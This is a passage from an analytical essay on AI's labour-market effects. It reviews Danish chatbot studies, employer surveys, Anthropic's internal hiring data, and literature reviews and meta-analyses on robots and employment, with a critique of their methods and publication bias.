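Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no difference, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction (the 2025 version of their paper had ruled out effects above 1 per cent). The result was similar for people who used chatbots daily, reported large time savings or had new AI-related tasks. Chatbot users did earn more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots, by about 9 per cent if their employers encouraged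 use and 4 per cent if not, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT.

Because the average time saving is only 3 per cent, a limit of 2 per cent on the rise in pay rules out that workers received the full value of the saved time, but they could still have received half of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard found more movement between occupations among chatbot users. By December 2024, users had shifted more work than non-users into the occupation they held at that date, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who have just started a job may have more reason to use a chatbot.

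The worker comparison misses people who had already lost their jobs and left these occupations, because the survey sampled only those still employed in them in June 2024. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard also used the official records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently where employers encouraged chatbot use than where they did not.

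Total employment at those workplaces also changed no differently, to within 2 per cent. The share of employees aged 22 to 25 fell in exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States, but it fell both at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that did not. Given the margin of error, encouraging chatbots would explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points.

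This seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's results for American firms, but the adopters in their study had advertised for AI integrators, which is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, and the gap in American payrolls kept widening after that.

Like the regional comparisons of robots, the Danish comparison misses any effect that is the same everywhere. For example, managers at all workplaces may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility alongside general economic conditions. They argue that wider effects on pay and total employment were small. Part of their evidence is that the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20 per cent.

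### What employers report

The US Census Bureau asks firms how AI has affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports the answers from November 2025 to February 2026. AI had increased employment at 2.3 per cent of firms, reduced it at 2.0 per cent and made no difference at 95.7 per cent. The answers had been nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

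These percentages count firms, so they do not show whether AI added or removed more jobs. If 23 firms each hire one person because of AI and 20 firms each cut ten jobs, more firms have grown than shrunk, but there is a net loss of 177 jobs.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. They expected employment to fall because output would grow less than productivity, as in the rows of the earlier table where elasticity is below 1. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

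Neither forecast is evidence of what AI will do. Executives know more about hiring plans, but most used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and had not yet seen any effect from it.

Employers seem to be altering jobs more readily than cutting them. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reaches that conclusion from surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles.

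There is less evidence on retraining. In the Danish survey, 39 per cent of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had access to training in how to use them. Workers with training were more likely to report new tasks, perhaps because employers trained them for those tasks. But learning to use a chatbot is different from retraining for another occupation, which a clerk would need to do if clerical work disappeared.

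Survey answers are more trustworthy on some questions than on others. Workers can usually say whether they have a new task or whether their employer has banned chatbots. In Denmark, colleagues gave similar answers about their employer's policy. Estimating how long a task would have taken without AI is much harder, as the METR trial showed. Workers' views on pay seem more reliable, since 97.7 per cent of Danish chatbot users reported no effect on their earnings, which agrees with the official records.

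Survey questions about AI's effect on jobs are harder to answer when firms adjust by hiring fewer people. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not count it as a job lost to AI, and may not know whether the firm would have filled it otherwise. A survey of employees cannot include the person who would have got the job. Companies also have reasons to distort their answers, such as to reassure staff or impress investors.

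A firm's own records avoid some of these problems. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, while employees produce more code and close more sales per person. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff began building tools to monitor them, which the researchers call "meta-work".

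Much of this meta-work would count as reinstatement under both definitions, and it appeared at the same firm while hiring shifted away from junior staff. But Anthropic is an AI developer studying itself, and few other employers have reorganised so thoroughly around the technology. The number of junior hires can also rise while their share falls, if the company is growing fast enough.

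## Literature reviews: counting studies for and against each effect

Studies of single firms, regions or occupations often disagree, so some economists review many of them together. Hötte and colleagues counted how many studies support replacement, reinstatement (which they define broadly) and the real income effect. They concluded that the job-creating effects of technology typically more than offset replacement. Their counts are good evidence that all three effects exist, but much weaker evidence about their relative sizes.

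### Selecting and coding 127 studies

Hötte and colleagues searched the journal database Web of Science for articles that mentioned technology together with labour or employment in the title, abstract or keywords. The search covered January 1988 to April 2021 and returned 8,748 records. Six researchers read the titles and abstracts and kept 252 articles that related a measure of technology to employment or unemployment. The three authors then divided these among themselves and kept the 127 that made a substantial empirical contribution and covered at least one developed country after the 1980s.

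For each effect that a study examined, they chose one of four labels. "Support" means the data supported the effect, and "depends" means the result varied between technologies or groups of workers. "Weak" means the effect was negligible or barely significant. "No support" means the effect was statistically insignificant or was in the opposite direction.

| Effect | Studies | Support | Depends | Weak | No support |
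|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 103 | 69 (67%) | 13 | 5 | 16 |
| Reinstatement | 79 | 64 (81%) | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Real income | 33 | 23 (70%) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

One study can appear in several rows, and 16 studies appear in all three. Separately, 89 studies estimated the net effect on employment. Of these, 26 (29 per cent) found a gain and 16 (18 per cent) found a loss. In another 31, the result depended on the technology or group, and in the remaining 16 it was weak.

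The results differ by type of technology:

| Technology | Support replacement | Support reinstatement | Net gain | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 13 of 15 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Computing and communications | 23 of 37 | 23 of 30 | 7 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| Innovation, from surveys of firms | 3 of 12 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Productivity growth and similar measures | 13 of 17 | 10 of 11 | 1 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
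| Other, such as patents or automation risk | 22 of 30 | 20 of 22 | 8 of 29 | 6 of 29 |

Support for the replacement effect is strongest for robots, which Hötte and colleagues regard as an almost pure automation technology. Computing mostly created work for highly skilled people and in services, so the new jobs differed from the lost ones. In the innovation studies, new products usually raised employment, while new processes had mixed effects.

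The difference between the results of the innovation studies and the productivity studies may have more to do with research design than with technology. Most of the innovation studies compare firms, so they can count jobs a firm adds by winning orders from rivals as a gain in employment. Most of the productivity studies cover whole industries or countries, so they also count the jobs those rivals lose.

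### Does job creation more than offset replacement?

Hötte and colleagues compare 69 studies that support replacement with 64 that support reinstatement and 23 that support the real income effect. But the last two groups overlap. Because 17 studies examined both job-creating effects, as few as 70 separate studies may support at least one of them, almost the same number as support replacement.

Even if a large majority of studies supported reinstatement, that would not show that more jobs appeared than disappeared. Suppose an insurer adopts software that eliminates 1,000 clerical jobs and creates 20 jobs for database administrators. A study of this insurer would support both replacement and reinstatement. Ten such studies would count as ten for each effect, although the ten insurers had lost a net 9,800 jobs. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that the studies' designs differ too much to compare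 effect sizes systematically.

The coding rules also make it easy for a study to be counted as evidence of job creation. A gain for one group of workers is enough to count as reinstatement, whatever happens to the others. A change in relative demand also counts as suggestive evidence. If an insurer has 100 clerks and 50 analysts and cuts 20 clerks, the number of analysts per clerk rises from 0.5 to 0.625, although the firm has not hired anyone. The same rule can exaggerate replacement. If the insurer keeps its 100 clerks and hires 10 more analysts, relative demand for clerks falls, but no clerk has lost a job. Hötte and colleagues make this second point and call such evidence indicative but not sufficient, but their totals do not separate studies that rely on it from studies that counted actual jobs.

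A study counts as support for the real income effect if it supports just one link in the chain from technology to spending and hiring. Of the 33 studies, 23 looked at productivity and only 3 at prices. Higher productivity is weak evidence of job creation, because replacement also raises productivity. Hötte and colleagues accept that evidence for one link does not establish the whole chain, and that few studies measured the resulting employment.

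Under these rules, one study can count in favour of several effects, including opposing ones. Autor and Salomons' study of 19 countries counts in favour of all three. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional study of robots found a net loss of jobs, but it counts in favour of the real income effect because it also found productivity gains. One of the 127 studies is itself a literature review, by Calvino and Virgillito (2018), so some research may be counted twice.

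The results on net employment are more relevant because they compare gains and losses directly. Of the 42 studies with a clear direction, 26 find net gains and 16 find net losses. If each study had been equally likely to find either, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The studies also share data and methods, so the count is less informative than 42 independent results would be. The count gives little reason to think that technology has usually reduced total employment since the 1980s, but it does not show that technology has usually raised it.

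Hötte and colleagues are "careful" about claiming a positive net effect, yet they "safely conclude" that job creation typically outweighs replacement. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the net effect must be positive if job creation outweighs replacement. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

Repeating the counts with only the 79 studies from higher-ranked journals gave similar results. This suggests that studies in lower-ranked journals did not drive the findings, but the check uses the same coding rules as the full count and has the same weaknesses.

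The review also ends too early to include much of the evidence described in earlier sections. Its 17 robot studies do not include Dauth and colleagues' work on German regions or the firm-level research from Spain and France. None of the 127 studies covers the recent wave of AI. In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Hötte and colleagues wrote that fears of widespread technological unemployment lacked an empirical base "at least so far". They left those words out of the published abstract, but they still warn against extrapolating to newer technologies in the conclusion.

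### Pooling estimates instead of counting studies

Counting studies can also mislead when the studies are small. Suppose a technology really does reduce employment, but each of 50 studies has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect. About 20 studies would support replacement and 30 would not, so a reviewer might conclude that the evidence was against it. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the studies' estimates, which can reveal an effect even when most of the estimates are too imprecise to show it alone.

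Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. For wages they had 195 estimates from 19 of the same studies. Some studies measured jobs per robot and others percentage changes in employment, so they converted every estimate into a partial correlation coefficient:

$$r=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+df}}$$

Here $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, and $df$, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its simple average for employment was −0.02, very close to zero.

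A partial correlation coefficient measures how closely robots and employment move together after allowing for other factors, not how many jobs are lost per robot. A coefficient near zero therefore does not necessarily mean that few jobs are lost. Suppose two studies both estimate that each robot eliminates three jobs, with a standard error of one job. If one study has 100 degrees of freedom and the other has 10,000, their coefficients are −0.29 and −0.03. The number of jobs lost per robot would be more useful for comparing replacement with job creation.

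The average is a net figure, so it does not separate replacement from job creation. It also hides differences between places. In Guarascio and colleagues' main model, with other features of the studies at their baseline values, the coefficient is about −0.10 for the United States and −0.01 for the European Union. Simple regressions gave more favourable results for employment than regressions that used instrumental variables, as we would expect if thriving firms buy more robots. The effect was more favourable for non-routine jobs than for routine ones.

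Guarascio and colleagues left out studies of how robots in one country affect jobs in another. Hötte and colleagues' review includes one, by Faber (2020), who found that robots used in the United States reduced employment in Mexican regions that rely on exporting there. Excluding such studies could make the worldwide effect look more favourable than it is.

### Testing for publication bias

If researchers and journals favour statistically significant results, the published average can be misleading. An estimate with a standard error of 0.10 must be about −0.20 or lower to be significantly negative, while one with a standard error of 0.01 only has to reach about −0.02. If insignificant results stay unpublished, the less precise studies that do appear will tend to report larger effects.

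Guarascio and colleagues tested for this pattern with the regression

$$r_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,SE_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is estimate $i$ from study $j$ and $SE_{ij}$ is its standard error. A negative $\beta_1$ means that less precise estimates are more negative, a possible sign of publication bias. $\beta_0$ estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

For employment, $\beta_1$ was negative in all six versions of the test but never clearly different from zero. The corrected effect, $\beta_0$, ranged from −0.006 to 0.024. Methods that relied on the most precise estimates gave effects from −0.004 to 0.007.

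For wages, the uncorrected average was −0.03, and Guarascio and colleagues concluded that negative results were more likely to be published. The evidence for this is mixed, because $\beta_1$ was significantly negative in only three of the six versions. Relying on the most precise estimates shrank the average effect to between −0.004 and −0.006. The journal version, *Robots vs. workers* (2025), draws the same conclusion.

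*Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) covers a much larger set of 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers. Like the other meta-analysis, it finds an overall effect that is close to zero and statistically insignificant, but unlike the other, it finds little general sign of publication bias. Their agreement on the average effect is not independent confirmation, since they draw on much of the same literature.

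Publication bias appears to be stronger in research on productivity. Schneider (2025) collected more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies in *Do robots boost productivity?* and found strong evidence that positive results were more likely to be published. The results suggest that robots have raised productivity only slightly, if at all.

This matters for Hötte and colleagues' count, in which productivity gains are the most common evidence for the real income effect. They acknowledge that high rates of support are unsurprising when journals rarely publish insignificant results, but they see no reason to think that this bias differs between their three effects, partly because the rates of support are similar. The rates could be similar even if the bias differs, because the true effects could differ too. The meta-analyses of robots suggest that the bias inflates support for the real income effect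 more than support for replacement.

### Reviews that include AI

Recent reviews mostly describe AI's effects on employment as small or uncertain. The International Labour Organization's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) brings together experiments, firm data and worker surveys from several countries. It reports that productivity gains are real but uneven and that large-scale job losses have been limited so far. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

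*Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* is a meta-analysis of 371 estimates from 19 studies published between 2019 and 2024. It found no evidence of publication bias. The estimates cover employment, wages, productivity, vacancies and demand for skills, which can move in different directions. If AI raised productivity by replacing workers, for example, an average across these outcomes could be close to zero. An Italian review, *L'impatto dell'IA generativa sul mercato del lavoro* (2025), reports that recent meta-analyses found no significant average effect of AI adoption on employment or wages.

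A statistically insignificant result may still be compatible with substantial job losses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, examined this for the United States, where workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working hours. They asked whether the data could rule out that employers had turned all of the saved time into lower employment.

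They re-estimated two earlier comparisons of occupations with different exposure to AI. In the first, originally made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, employment would fall by about 0.36 per cent for every 1 per cent of work time spent using AI if all the saved time turned into job losses. The data were compatible with a fall of up to 0.39 per cent. In the second, the corresponding figures were 0.35 and 0.45 per cent. Neither comparison could therefore rule out that all the saved time turned into job losses, although the first came close.

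These calculations assume that time spent using AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure score, and that employment responds the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their analysis shows only that these comparisons were too imprecise to rule out the job losses, not that the losses happened. Under Hötte and colleagues' coding, such imprecise results could count as "no support" for replacement.

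Reinstatement is even harder to assess in reviews of AI. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, note that most of the studies they reviewed concern job losses or changes to existing jobs, and that few assess job creation. They knew of no academic work that systematically tried to predict new occupations. Over 70 per cent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which leaves out much of the complex work where new tasks might appear. A small number of studies supporting reinstatement would therefore be weak evidence of how many jobs AI had created.
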